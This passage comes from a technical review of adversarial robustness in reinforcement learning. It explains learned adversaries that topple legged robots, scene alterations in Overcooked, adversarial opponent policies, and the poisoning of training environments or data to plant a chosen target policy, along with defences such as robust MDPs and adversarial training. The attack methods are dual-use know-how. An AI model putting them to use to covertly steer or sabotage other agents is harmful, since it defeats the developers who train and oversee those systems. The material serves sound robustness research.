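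To repair the policy, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it in simulation with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. The adversary could now use all three kinds of disturbance. They kept its share small because frequent attacks can make a policy overcautious. Newly trained adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, both in simulation and in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5° and even when an operator also disturbed the real robot. The robot's accuracy in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s across four kinds of terrain. The fine-tuned policy also performed better on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy. These surfaces physically test altered dynamics, though nobody optimized them to defeat the policy.

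A failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe. An adversary tends to settle on one strategy in each training run, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness. Training a policy with random disturbances doesn't guarantee safety either. In another simulated test, they trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy trained without pushes, but a learned adversary limited to 100 N still made it fall. Fine-tuning against an adversary further increased the force needed to cause a fall.

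### Objects moved before the start

An attacker who rearranges a scene doesn't need to time the attack. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* allows only static changes that could have arisen in normal play. It measures their size by counting physical alterations instead of changed pixels, with a limit of three alterations in the experiments.

The setting is Overcooked, a two-dimensional game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, pour the finished soup into dishes and serve it. One policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controls both cooks. All counters are normally empty at the start. The attacker can put an onion or a dish on an empty counter within the cooks' reach, or put onions in an empty pot, and each counts as one alteration.

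Playing complete games for every possible arrangement would take too long, so the attack estimates each arrangement's effect from recorded games. For every recorded state s_t, it takes the action a*_t that the policy preferred and calculates how much an added object would reduce that action's probability. The estimated total reduction is

J(ŝ₀) = Σₜ ∇π(a*_t | s_t) · (s₀ − ŝ₀),

where s₀ is the normal starting scene, ŝ₀ the altered one, and ∇π the gradient of the action's probability with respect to the contents of the kitchen. The formula treats the added object as if it stayed in place for the whole game, and it ignores the consequences of earlier mistakes. The attack discards objects that often appeared in the same place in the recorded games, because the policy is used to them. It then scores each remaining alteration separately and combines the most harmful ones.

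The table gives average scores for two of the six kitchen layouts. "Random" means that the objects were placed without knowledge of the policy.

| Training | Coordination Ring: normal / random / computed | Cross: normal / random / computed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra training | 341.8 / 88.4 / 36.8 | 399.5 / 36.1 / 5.0 |
| RADIAL | 273.6 / 138.8 / 103.1 | 287.6 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Varied starting scenes | 311.7 / 240.2 / 221.1 | 391.7 / 173.3 / 90.8 |
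| Boosted Adversarial Training | 372.8 / 269.6 / 197.2 | 459.7 / 279.4 / 196.3 |

The computed attack reduced the ordinary agent's score on the Cross layout by 99%, but randomly placed objects reduced it by 91%. An attacker who can't obtain the network can therefore do almost as much damage by placing objects at random. Arrangements computed against other agents were less effective than those computed against the victim, but more effective than random ones. The retrained agents scored much higher, so the altered kitchens still allowed plenty of soup to be served. This suggests that the ordinary agent failed because it reacted badly to the extra objects.

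RADIAL, an existing defence against small changes to an agent's input, helped only modestly. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* proposes Boosted Adversarial Training instead. The method begins with supervised learning because simply continuing to train the agent in altered kitchens may not work, as a disabled agent serves no soup and so receives no reward to learn from. In normal kitchens the new policy learns to copy the old one closely, and in altered kitchens it learns to act roughly as the old one would have without the extra objects. The training target in altered kitchens is deliberately less certain than the original policy, to leave the agent room to adapt. For example, if the original policy gives one of two actions a probability of 88%, the target might be 79%. Reinforcement learning then continues from the new policy in a mixture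 of normal and altered kitchens.

Reinforcement learning from the same varied scenes provides much of the protection even without the supervised stage. Under the computed attack, the new method had a clear advantage for self-play agents on only two of the six layouts, and its average was lower on Coordination Ring. Its scores in normal kitchens were higher on all six layouts. The paper leaves three-dimensional scenes and real robots to future work.

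### Opponents trained against a frozen policy

An attacker may also control another agent in the victim's environment. Gleave and colleagues studied this in two-player games between simulated robots, taken from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). In *You Shall Not Pass*, for example, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had learned the games by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents, which should make them hard to beat.

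In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. If T gives its probability and the opponent follows the policy π_α, then the victim experiences the dynamics

P(s′ | s, a_v) = Σ π_α(a_α | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v),

where a_v and a_α are the actions of the victim and the opponent, and the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions. Changing the opponent therefore changes the victim's dynamics. The same calculation works in the other direction. Because the victim's policy is frozen, it is simply part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a way to beat it. The adversary needs no access to the victim's network, only the opportunity to play against it.

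Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so seeing an unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough on its own to make the runner lose.

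To test whether the adversary worked through the victim's observations, the researchers replaced the victim's reading of the opponent's position with a fixed value. This "masked" victim won 99% of games against the adversary. Against a normal opponent, masking hurt the victim, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore won through what it made the victim observe, even though it formally changed the dynamics. In this respect it resembles a poster on a wall, except that it can move in response to the victim. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the result to rock-paper-scissors because the adversary beats the normal victim, the masked victim beats the adversary, and the normal victim does better than the masked victim against ordinary opponents.

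The attack was less effective where the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game between humanoids, a player that falls loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and instead knelt in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the others, fewer than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse in the same game between four-legged Ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer of its opponent's joint positions, 15 for an Ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. A four-legged body is also harder to unbalance, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

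Fine-tuning the runner against its adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner fine-tuned only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker, while one that also trained against normal blockers kept most of its skill. When the researchers repeated the attack on both runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but by physically tripping the runner. This is some progress, since the runners no longer failed merely because they saw a strange posture.

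Later attacks improved on these results in some games. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) adds a component that learns to imitate the victim. Its adversaries won significantly more often than those of earlier methods in the penalty shoot-out and the humanoid sumo game, though not in *You Shall Not Pass*. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) compares a constrained form of the attack with the unconstrained one that Gleave and colleagues used. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot against a moving obstacle, which it treats as an agent that tries to get in the robot's way. It makes this agent stronger as the robot's navigation policy improves.

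### What each attacker must control and know

| Attack | During the run, the attacker must control | Beforehand, the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned pushes | forces on the robot, adjusted to live readings of its state | a simulator and a copy of the policy to run |
| False commands and orientation | data inside the robot or on its command link | a simulator and a copy of the policy to run |
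| Moved objects | nothing | access to the scene, and the network or a similar one for a computed arrangement |
| Opposing agent | one other body in the same space | many games against the frozen policy |

Learned pushes are the hardest to carry out because the adversary reads the robot's joints and can change the force at every control step, which a person with a pole can't do. The volunteer experiment shows that an adversary needs neither joint readings nor rapid changes, but the slower adversary in that experiment could also override some of the robot's commands.

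Moving objects requires the least from the attacker, and the Overcooked results suggest that it can work without knowledge of the policy. An opposing agent needs no electronic access during the attack, but it must be trained first. At 50 steps per second, 20 million training steps would take more than four and a half days without a break. On a real robot, the training would also involve many falls, so this attacker too would probably want a simulator and a copy of the policy.

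### Tests on real legged robots since 2025

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested policies on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, in a touchdown game against a human opponent. One player tries to reach a line before time runs out, and the other defends it. The robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Trackers on both players supplied their positions.

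The robot's policy had learned the game together with a safety filter, a separate component that replaces an action if it seems likely to lead to a failure. The filter had learned against a simulated opponent that tried to cause failures. With this method, the robot scored in seven of ten trials as attacker and defended successfully in seven of ten as defender. It broke a safety rule in two attacking trials and one defending trial. The best of the four comparison methods succeeded in five attacking trials and six defending trials, but with so few trials the difference could easily be luck. The weakest method broke a safety rule in all ten of its attacking trials.

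The human opponent reached average peak speeds of more than 2 m/s against the new policy and used moves that the policy had not met in training. But a person improvising for ten rounds is a weaker test than an adversary trained for millions of steps. In simulation, the strongest of Wu and colleagues' nine kinds of policy won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the new one. The comparison methods lost by much larger margins, of 54 to 75 points. However, these opponents had all learned to play the game in general, and nobody trained one specifically against the frozen policy, the way Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries. Because a fall loses the game, opponents also could not use the trick of lying on the ground.

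Other recent work uses learned attackers in simulation. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid policies, meant for a real robot, against an attacker that interferes with sensor readings, actions and joint torques and is rewarded only for making the robot unstable. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks walking policies for simulated models of two commercial robots, ANYmal and Aliengo.

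## Poisoning the environment in which an agent learns

In environment poisoning, the attacker changes the environment while the agent is still learning, whereas the attacks described so far target a trained policy. The attacker can restore the environment afterwards. For example, someone who wants a delivery robot to take a longer route could keep the short corridor slippery during training. The robot would learn to avoid the corridor, and once its policy was frozen, it would keep avoiding it even when the floor was dry.

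Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, showed how to compute changes to an environment's dynamics that alter what an agent learns. Earlier poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning had altered only the rewards.

### Making the target policy the best one

The attacker chooses a target policy π†, which specifies the action they want the agent to take in every state. They alter the rewards R and the transition dynamics P, but not the learning algorithm, until the target policy is optimal. An agent that learns well will then find that policy without further interference. The attacker has to know the original rewards and dynamics but not which algorithm the agent uses.

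Rakhsha and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited time, written ρ(π). This suits tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's stock. In the altered environment, the scores must satisfy

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

Here ε is a margin, whereas earlier it was a limit on pixel changes. Without a margin, an agent with slightly wrong estimates could easily settle on a policy that scores almost as well as the target.

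Many altered environments can meet this condition, and the attacker wants the one that differs least from the original, to avoid detection. In an extended version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the cost of altering action a in state s is

C_r · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p · Σ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)|,

where the hats mark altered values and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The weights C_r and C_p set how heavily changes to rewards and to transitions count. The total cost can be the sum over all states and actions, the largest single value, or something in between. There is also a floor: no transition probability may fall below a fixed fraction of its original value, which keeps every state reachable.

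### A choice between two actions

In a simplified example, an agent chooses between actions a and b. Either action can lead to either of two end states, worth 10 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action a reaches the better state with probability 0.8, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Action b reaches it with probability 0.6, for a Q-value of 5.4. The agent would learn to choose a, but the attacker wants it to choose b, with b's Q-value exceeding a's by 0.45.

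If the attacker alters only action a, the Q-value of a must fall to 4.95, so its probability of success must be 0.55. The attacker could instead make a worse and b better by equal amounts. With C_p = 1, the total cost for the two actions is 0.5 either way, but splitting the change lowers the largest cost for any one action from 0.5 to 0.25.

Now suppose that no probability may fall below 80% of its original value. The attacker can lower a's probability of success only to 0.64, so a is still better than b. They can also reduce b's probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.32, but the gap is then 0.36 and the attack fails.

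| Change | a succeeds | b succeeds | Q(a) | Q(b) | Q(b) − Q(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 7.20 | 5.40 | −1.80 |
| Only a | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 | 0.45 |
| Both equally | 0.675 | 0.725 | 6.075 | 6.525 | 0.45 |
| Only a, 80% floor | 0.64 | 0.60 | 5.76 | 5.40 | −0.36 |
| Both, 80% floor | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5.76 | 6.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who can also change rewards has another option. If a's success probability is 0.64 and b is unaltered, subtracting 0.81 from the immediate reward for a lowers a's Q-value to 4.95.

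The margin in this example is a difference between Q-values in one state, whereas ε is a difference between the scores of whole policies. The difference in policy scores equals the Q-value gap multiplied by the share of time the agent spends in that state when it takes the rival action there. If that share is a fifth, a Q-value gap of 0.45 gives a score difference of 0.09. The attacker therefore needs a larger Q-value gap to reach the same ε in a state the agent rarely visits.

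### Checking one state at a time

With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| policies, so the attacker has to satisfy |A|^|S| − 1 constraints. For 100 states and two actions, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are |S||A| − |S| of these, or 100 in the same example.

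The proof starts with a target policy that scores at least ε higher than each of its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. No change in a single state improves the target, so it is the best policy overall. Any policy that differs from it in, say, three states scores lower, so in at least one of those states, switching to the target's action doesn't lower that policy's score. This switch leaves two differences, and repeating the step leaves one. The result is a neighbour of the target that scores at least as well as the policy with three differences. Since the neighbour scores at least ε below the target, that policy does too.

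### What the attack costs and when it is impossible

Rakhsha and colleagues calculate how much the Q-value of each rival action must fall relative to that of the target's action. In the two-action example, this is 2.25, the sum of a's lead of 1.8 and the margin of 0.45. They use these amounts to bound the size of the smallest change to the environment that makes the attack succeed.

The upper limit comes from building an attack that works. An attacker who changes only rewards can subtract the required amount from the reward for each rival action. An attacker who changes transitions can make the rival actions lead less often to good states and more often to the worst one. Moving a probability of m from a state worth V_high to one worth V_low reduces the Q-value by γ · m · (V_high − V_low) and costs 2m · C_p. Each unit of cost therefore lowers the Q-value by

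γ(V_high − V_low) / (2C_p),

compared with 1/C_r for a change in reward. In the example, with both weights at 1, this is 4.5 against 1, so changing transitions is much cheaper. The attack behind the upper limit in the extended paper alters transitions wherever they are the cheaper option, as far as the floor allows, and makes up the rest with rewards.

The lower limit applies to every successful attack. It rises with the largest lead that any rival action had at the start. It falls as the difference in value between the best and worst states grows, because a small shift in probability then has a large effect. For attacks on transitions alone, it is also proportional to the floor, which Rakhsha and colleagues set at 0.0001 in their experiments. The limit there is therefore close to zero and gives a defender very little reassurance.

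An attacker can always make the target policy the best by changing only the rewards, but not always by changing only the transitions. Transitions determine which states the agent visits, which makes no difference if every state gives the same reward. More generally, a policy's score is an average of rewards, so if all the rewards differ by less than ε, no policy can outscore another by ε.

### Steering an agent as it learns

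Some agents plan with a complete model of the environment that they are given, so the attacker can give them an altered one. Others start with no knowledge of the rewards R or transition probabilities P and learn by acting. Rakhsha and colleagues attack these learners by computing an altered environment in advance. At every step, the attacker then draws the reward and next state from the altered environment instead of the original.

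The attack works on any learner whose mistakes become steadily rarer. Researchers measure these mistakes by regret, the total reward a learner has missed by not following the best policy from the start. Because the target is now the best policy by a margin ε, every departure from it adds to regret. After T steps, the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target is therefore at most roughly proportional to Regret(T) / (εT). For the learning algorithm UCRL, regret grows at most a little faster than the square root of T, so with 100 times as many steps, the limit on this share falls to about a tenth.

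An attacker who alters the results of the target actions has to keep doing so for as long as the agent takes them, so the total amount of interference keeps growing. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by altering only the results of the other actions. In the two-action example, the attacker would lower a's success rate to 0.55 and leave b alone. Once the agent has settled on b, the attacker has to interfere only on the rare occasions when the agent tries a again. This restriction also makes the best attack easier to compute, because the problem splits into a small, separate problem for each non-target action in each state.

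### Results in two small environments

The main test environment was a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action worked as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random state. The target policy was to go right everywhere. Attacks that could change rewards succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible at margins above 0.85, or above 0.75 in the extended version, with a discount factor of 0.99. Attacks on both rewards and transitions could require much smaller changes than attacks on either alone.

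Rakhsha and colleagues also measured how long it took to compute attacks as they lengthened the chain. With 100 states, finding an attack on rewards took 0.6 seconds, one on transitions took 127 seconds, and a combined attack took 273 seconds. A combined attack that left the target actions alone took only 1.3 seconds.

In the online tests, with a margin of 0.1, this restricted attack made the UCRL learner follow the target policy while the attacker's average cost kept falling. The unrestricted attack also steered the learner, but its total cost grew in proportion to the number of steps. Against Q-learning, which learns a table of Q-values from experience, the restricted attack's average cost levelled off because the learner kept taking occasional random actions. A navigation task with nine states showed the same pattern.

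These experiments confirm the theory, but both environments are tiny and the attacker knew them completely. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this type of attack requires finite numbers of states and actions. A robot arm with continuous joint torques doesn't meet this requirement.

### Changing the terrain as the victim learns

Few attackers could set each transition probability separately. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker instead changes physical settings that determine the probabilities, such as the height of the ground. After each change, the attacker lets the victim learn for a while, then looks at the resulting policy and chooses the next change.

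This gives two nested decision processes. The inner one is the victim's ordinary learning problem. In the outer one, the attacker is also a reinforcement-learning agent. Its state is the victim's current policy and the changes made so far, its action is another change, and its next state depends on what the victim learns in the following interval. Reinforcement learning suits this problem better than it suited Pan and colleagues' search for harmful physical parameters, because each change affects the policy the attacker faces next.

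At each interval i, the attacker pays the cost

c_i = Σ q_i(s) π_i(a | s) · D_KL( T_i(s′ | s, a) π_i(a′ | s′) ‖ T_0(s′ | s, a) π*(a′ | s′) ),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. T_i and π_i are the current dynamics and the victim's current policy, T_0 is the original dynamics, π* is the target policy, and q_i(s) is the share of time the victim spends in state s. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares what the victim does now with the attacker's ideal, the target policy in an unaltered environment. Since the divergence uses the logarithm of each product, the cost splits into two parts, one for the change to the environment and one for the victim's distance from the target. The target need not cover every state, so the attacker can specify actions only along a chosen path.

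Xu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated terrain made of square cells, where the chance of moving to the next cell depended on the two cells' relative heights. The victim lost one point per step and normally learned the quickest route to its destination, while the attacker wanted it to take another. By the end of training, the victim chose the attacker's action in 95% of the target states, compared with 40% under an existing attack on rewards and 85% under a stronger version that also fixed some of the victim's Q-values. In a second task with two possible destinations, the figure for Xu and colleagues' attack was 94%.

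These comparisons show which attack steered the victim better, but not which was harder to notice, because a change in reward and a change in terrain have no common scale. The changes could also be large. In the task with two destinations, one change added 0.793 to the probability that a particular action would leave the victim where it was. "Minimal" poisoning refers to the smallest change the search could find, which a developer might still notice easily.

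### Attacking a learner the attacker knows less about

The attacker plans the attack by training against a proxy for the victim, whose learning algorithm the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues then tested these strategies on victims with different algorithms. They argue that the strategies should carry over because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how efficiently an agent finds it.

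Xu and colleagues used three algorithms, Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo learning, for proxies and victims. Every strategy passed 80% success within 3,000 steps, though those trained on the Monte Carlo proxy did noticeably worse than those trained on the Q-learning proxy. They attribute the difference partly to Q-learning's wider exploration, which exposes the attacker to a greater variety of policies. Their argument for transfer depends on the victim getting close to the best policy. These algorithms can do so on a small grid, but an agent with a large neural network may settle on a worse policy, and the attacker's changes might then have a different effect.

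In these tests the attacker could still read the victim's policy. Xu and colleagues removed this access too, and used a neural network to infer the policy from a record of the victim's states and actions. The attack eventually worked as well as before but took longer, partly because the attacker first had to collect enough data on the victim's behaviour. The attacker also still needed full knowledge of the training environment's original dynamics, because they appear in the cost function.

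### An unknown learner in an unknown environment

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, also dropped this requirement. They call their attack double-black-box because the attacker knows neither the victim's learning algorithm and policy nor the environment's rewards and dynamics. The attacker can only change some physical settings and watch what the victim does. The nested decision processes remain, but the attacker can no longer calculate the divergence and needs a substitute for it.

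The substitute comes from an encoder, a neural network that reads a trajectory (a recorded sequence of states and actions) and condenses it into a short list of numbers, z. Two more networks, called decoders, make z informative:

- The policy decoder uses z and the victim's current state to predict its action.
- The dynamics decoder uses z, the current state and the action to predict the next state.

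During training, the encoder reads one trajectory and the decoders make predictions about another, so the list z has to capture what the two trajectories share, namely the victim's policy and the environment's behaviour, rather than the details of a single run.

The attacker also needs trajectories that show the desired behaviour, which the encoder turns into z*. The cost is then

c = (1 − ω) · (1 − cos(z, z*)) + ω · ‖e − e₀‖ / ‖e_limit − e₀‖.

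The cosine is 1 when z and z* point in the same direction, which the encoder should ensure when the victim behaves as the attacker wants. The second part measures how far the physical settings e have moved from their original values e₀, relative to the furthest they can move. This part is necessary because z reflects only changes that affected the victim, so raising a hill that the victim never visits would not be reflected in z. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about leaving the environment as it was.

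On the simulated terrain, this attack did about as well as the earlier one, which had full knowledge. Raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the total change to the terrain by 25%, and two-thirds of that reduction came from raising ω from 0 to 0.1. Less conspicuous attacks were harder to learn. The attacker needed 300 training episodes with ω = 0.1 and 800 with ω = 0.5. Learning a strategy took about 23 hours on one graphics card, a fifth longer than with full knowledge.

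Xu and colleagues then attacked neural-network policies in LunarLander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The attacker controlled the strength and direction of the wind, changing it every 80 episodes, and wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. A DQN victim learned to hover within two of these 80-episode intervals. PPO and VPG, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning Q-values for each action, took three and ten intervals respectively. These numbers were the same whether the proxy used DQN or PPO, so the victim's algorithm mattered more than the proxy's. VPG probably took the longest because it updates its policy least often.

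An attack in this experiment counted as successful if the cosine similarity between the victim's trajectories and the desired ones, as represented by the attacker's own encoder, exceeded 0.9. Because the attack optimises this similarity, the measure is a weaker test than counting how often the craft hovered. However, Xu and colleagues report that DQN and PPO victims followed the desired trajectories in the normal simulator, without the attacker's wind, so the effect of the poisoning outlasted the altered environment.

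The attacker in this experiment had more access than "double-black-box" suggests. Xu and colleagues modified the reward to train their own hovering policy, which produced the desired trajectories. The attacker also practised on proxies that repeatedly restarted learning from scratch. A real attacker would need a copy of the simulator, or something very close to it, to do either.

### Who could change a training environment

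One objection is that few attackers control an agent's training environment. Many agents train in a simulator on the developer's own computers. *Spiking Pitch Black* claims that third parties can easily reach the environment's settings, but it gives no example of how. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) also object, in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, that the earlier attack lacks a workable way to alter those settings.

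An employee, or someone who tampers with simulator files that many developers download, could change the simulated friction or wind. But a person with this access might also be able to alter the reward function or replace the finished policy. An attacker with all these options would have reason to poison the environment mainly if the developers check their physical settings less carefully than the rest of the system, which is plausible because a wrong friction value looks like an ordinary mistake.

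The threat is more convincing when an agent keeps learning in an environment it shares with outsiders. Rakhsha and colleagues give two examples: stock management, where supply and demand determine what happens next, and conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far. A competitor could place and cancel orders to change the consequences of a stock-keeping agent's decisions, without breaking into any computer system. But to carry out the computed attack, the competitor would have to know the original probabilities and react differently to each of the agent's choices. Li and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, some of whom coordinated to make it produce racist messages. Tay shows that outsiders can corrupt a system that learns from them, but it isn't evidence that anyone can tune an environment precisely enough to teach a chosen policy.

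Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the environment is easier for an attacker to reach than the rewards. Some robots calculate their own rewards from built-in sensors, which an outsider can't adjust, while the ground they drive over is exposed. This is a good reason to study changes to terrain, although Xu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

A developer can look for poisoning by testing the trained policy in a copy of the environment that the attacker hasn't touched. A spacecraft that hovers instead of landing would fail this test immediately. A target policy that differs from normal behaviour in only a few rarely visited states would be harder to catch. If the agent goes on learning after the environment returns to normal, it may unlearn the attacker's policy, because that policy is no longer the best one.

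### Falsified training data

Li and colleagues propose an attack in which the attacker sits between the environment and the agent and edits the records from which the agent learns. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the attacker falsifies the last two. The environment itself doesn't change. The visual backdoor on a mobile robot, mentioned earlier, also works through altered training data. Both attacks require access to the data, so securing it against tampering would stop them, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from reshaping the ground.

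To falsify a transition, the attacker replaces the true next state, with probability k, by one drawn at random from the n states that could have followed. To the learner, the dynamics then appear to be

P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1 − k) · P(s′ | s, a) + k / n

for each possible next state. The attacker has to know which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. In exchange, they can only make the outcomes look more evenly spread than they are. In the two-action example, falsifying the records for a can make its success appear to fall from 0.8 towards 0.5, but never below. To reach 0.55 the attacker needs k = 0.83. Half of the random draws would happen to match the truth, so about 42% of the records for a would be false.

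Li and colleagues combined these edits with false rewards and tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. The agent would normally have moved right at one cell. In five runs, it learned on average to move down instead, towards cells that carried a penalty, with the Q-value margin of 1.0 that the attacker had set.

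## Training policies to withstand altered dynamics

Developers can also protect a policy by changing the training environment. A robot trained on slippery floors, with heavy loads and under sudden pushes should cope better when an attacker creates these conditions. Developers have to decide which changes to include and how severe to make them. If the changes are too severe, the robot may learn nothing useful, or learn to stay where it is.

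### Planning for the worst dynamics in a set

In 2005, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the idea of a robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single transition rule P with a set B of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. The goal is the policy with the best return under the worst dynamics in the set:

max_π min_{P ∈ B} E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

For the delivery robot, B might contain every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8. Each policy has a friction at which it does worst, and the robust policy is the one whose worst result is highest.

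For small problems, an algorithm called robust value iteration finds this policy. It starts with every Q-value at zero and repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← min_{P ∈ B(s, a)} Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ].

Without the "min", this is the standard way to calculate the best policy for known dynamics. In their 2026 paper on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues give a proof that the robust version converges. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce it to 1% of its original size.

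The update picks the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. This gives the right answer only if the set allows every such combination, a property called sa-rectangularity. A set of floors, each with uniform friction, doesn't have this property. Low friction may be worst where the robot brakes and high friction worst where it turns on the spot. The update would combine both, so the resulting policy would be optimized for a floor that isn't in the set.

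Assuming the worst at every step can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose the robot must cross a loading dock in 20 moves, with a 1% chance of falling off the edge on each move. It earns 10 for crossing, loses 10 for falling and gets nothing for staying put. Without discounting, trying to cross earns 6.4 on average. If the set allows a 5% chance of falling on every move, the robot gets across only 36% of the time in the worst case. Trying to cross then earns −2.8 on average, so the best robust policy is to stay put. If a puddle could make only two of the moves that dangerous, trying to cross would still earn 5.1. Schott and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world, where robust value iteration with a fairly large set produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal.

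According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, these classical methods usually require a table of states or a linear model, and they don't scale to complex environments. Developers of neural-network policies therefore use approximations.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is the simplest of these approximations. At the start of each training episode, a program randomly draws physical parameters such as mass and friction from ranges set by the developer. The policy then trains as usual. This method is common in robotics and needs no adversary.

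Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the sampled conditions, so a policy can score well while failing badly in a few of them. Suppose one policy earns 100 on nine out of ten floors and 0 on the tenth, while another earns 80 on all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first because its average is 90, whereas the max-min objective selects the second because it never earns less than 80.

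A measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two objectives. It is the average return over the worst share q of runs:

CVaR_q = E[ Z | Z is in the lowest share q of returns ],

where Z is the return of a run. With q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks it approaches the worst case. In the ten-floor example, the two policies tie at q = 0.5, because the worst five floors of the uneven policy also average 80. At any smaller q, the steady policy wins.

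### A trained opponent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary to produce runs in which a policy does badly, so that the policy could train on them. They argued that nobody can list every way the real world might differ from a simulator, but that many differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes motion.

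The policy and the adversary play a game in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. The training loop has two stages:

1. The adversary stays fixed while the policy trains under its forces for a set number of updates.
2. The policy stays fixed while the adversary learns to do more damage.

The loop repeats until neither the policy nor the adversary changes much. The adversary has to keep learning because otherwise the policy could learn to resist only one particular pattern of pushes.

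Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in MuJoCo. The adversary pushed on the foot in Hopper, for example, and on the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policies scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, while the best ordinary policies scored 5,093 and 5,418. On the other three tasks, the adversarially trained policies scored the same or slightly lower. When the researchers changed the mass of the torso or the friction of the ground, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward than the ordinary ones.

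The forces the adversary learned to apply help explain why. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced friction. If a foot presses down with 50 N, lifting it with 5 N reduces its grip by 10%, as a 10% lower friction coefficient would. The policy therefore trained on something like a slippery floor, although the simulator's friction coefficient never changed.

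### Disturbances from the policy's own gradient

Also in 2017, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, calculated the disturbances directly, without training an adversary. At each step of a training run, their program decides at random whether to interfere. If it does, it draws physical parameters between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then shifts them by

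δ = ε · ∇η,

where η is the squared size of the policy's action and ∇η is its gradient with respect to those parameters. The shift favours conditions in which the policy acts more forcefully, which can make a robot unstable. After a batch of runs, the policy learns from the results, and the loop starts again. The chance of interference at each step rises during training from zero to as much as 50%, so the policy first learns the task undisturbed.

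This takes less computation than training an adversary, but forceful actions aren't always bad, and the gradient doesn't reflect what happens later in the run. The calculation also requires a policy that receives the physical parameters as inputs. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that a real-world robot usually doesn't have this information.

Mandlekar and colleagues compared ordinary policies on four MuJoCo tasks with policies trained under random parameter changes and policies trained under the calculated changes. Both kinds of altered training made policies much more robust to different masses and frictions. The calculated changes tended to give higher rewards than the random ones, but the researchers found it unclear whether the benefit was substantial. Results varied so much between training runs that the comparison used the best of 15 agents for each method, so a developer who trained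 only one agent might do much worse.

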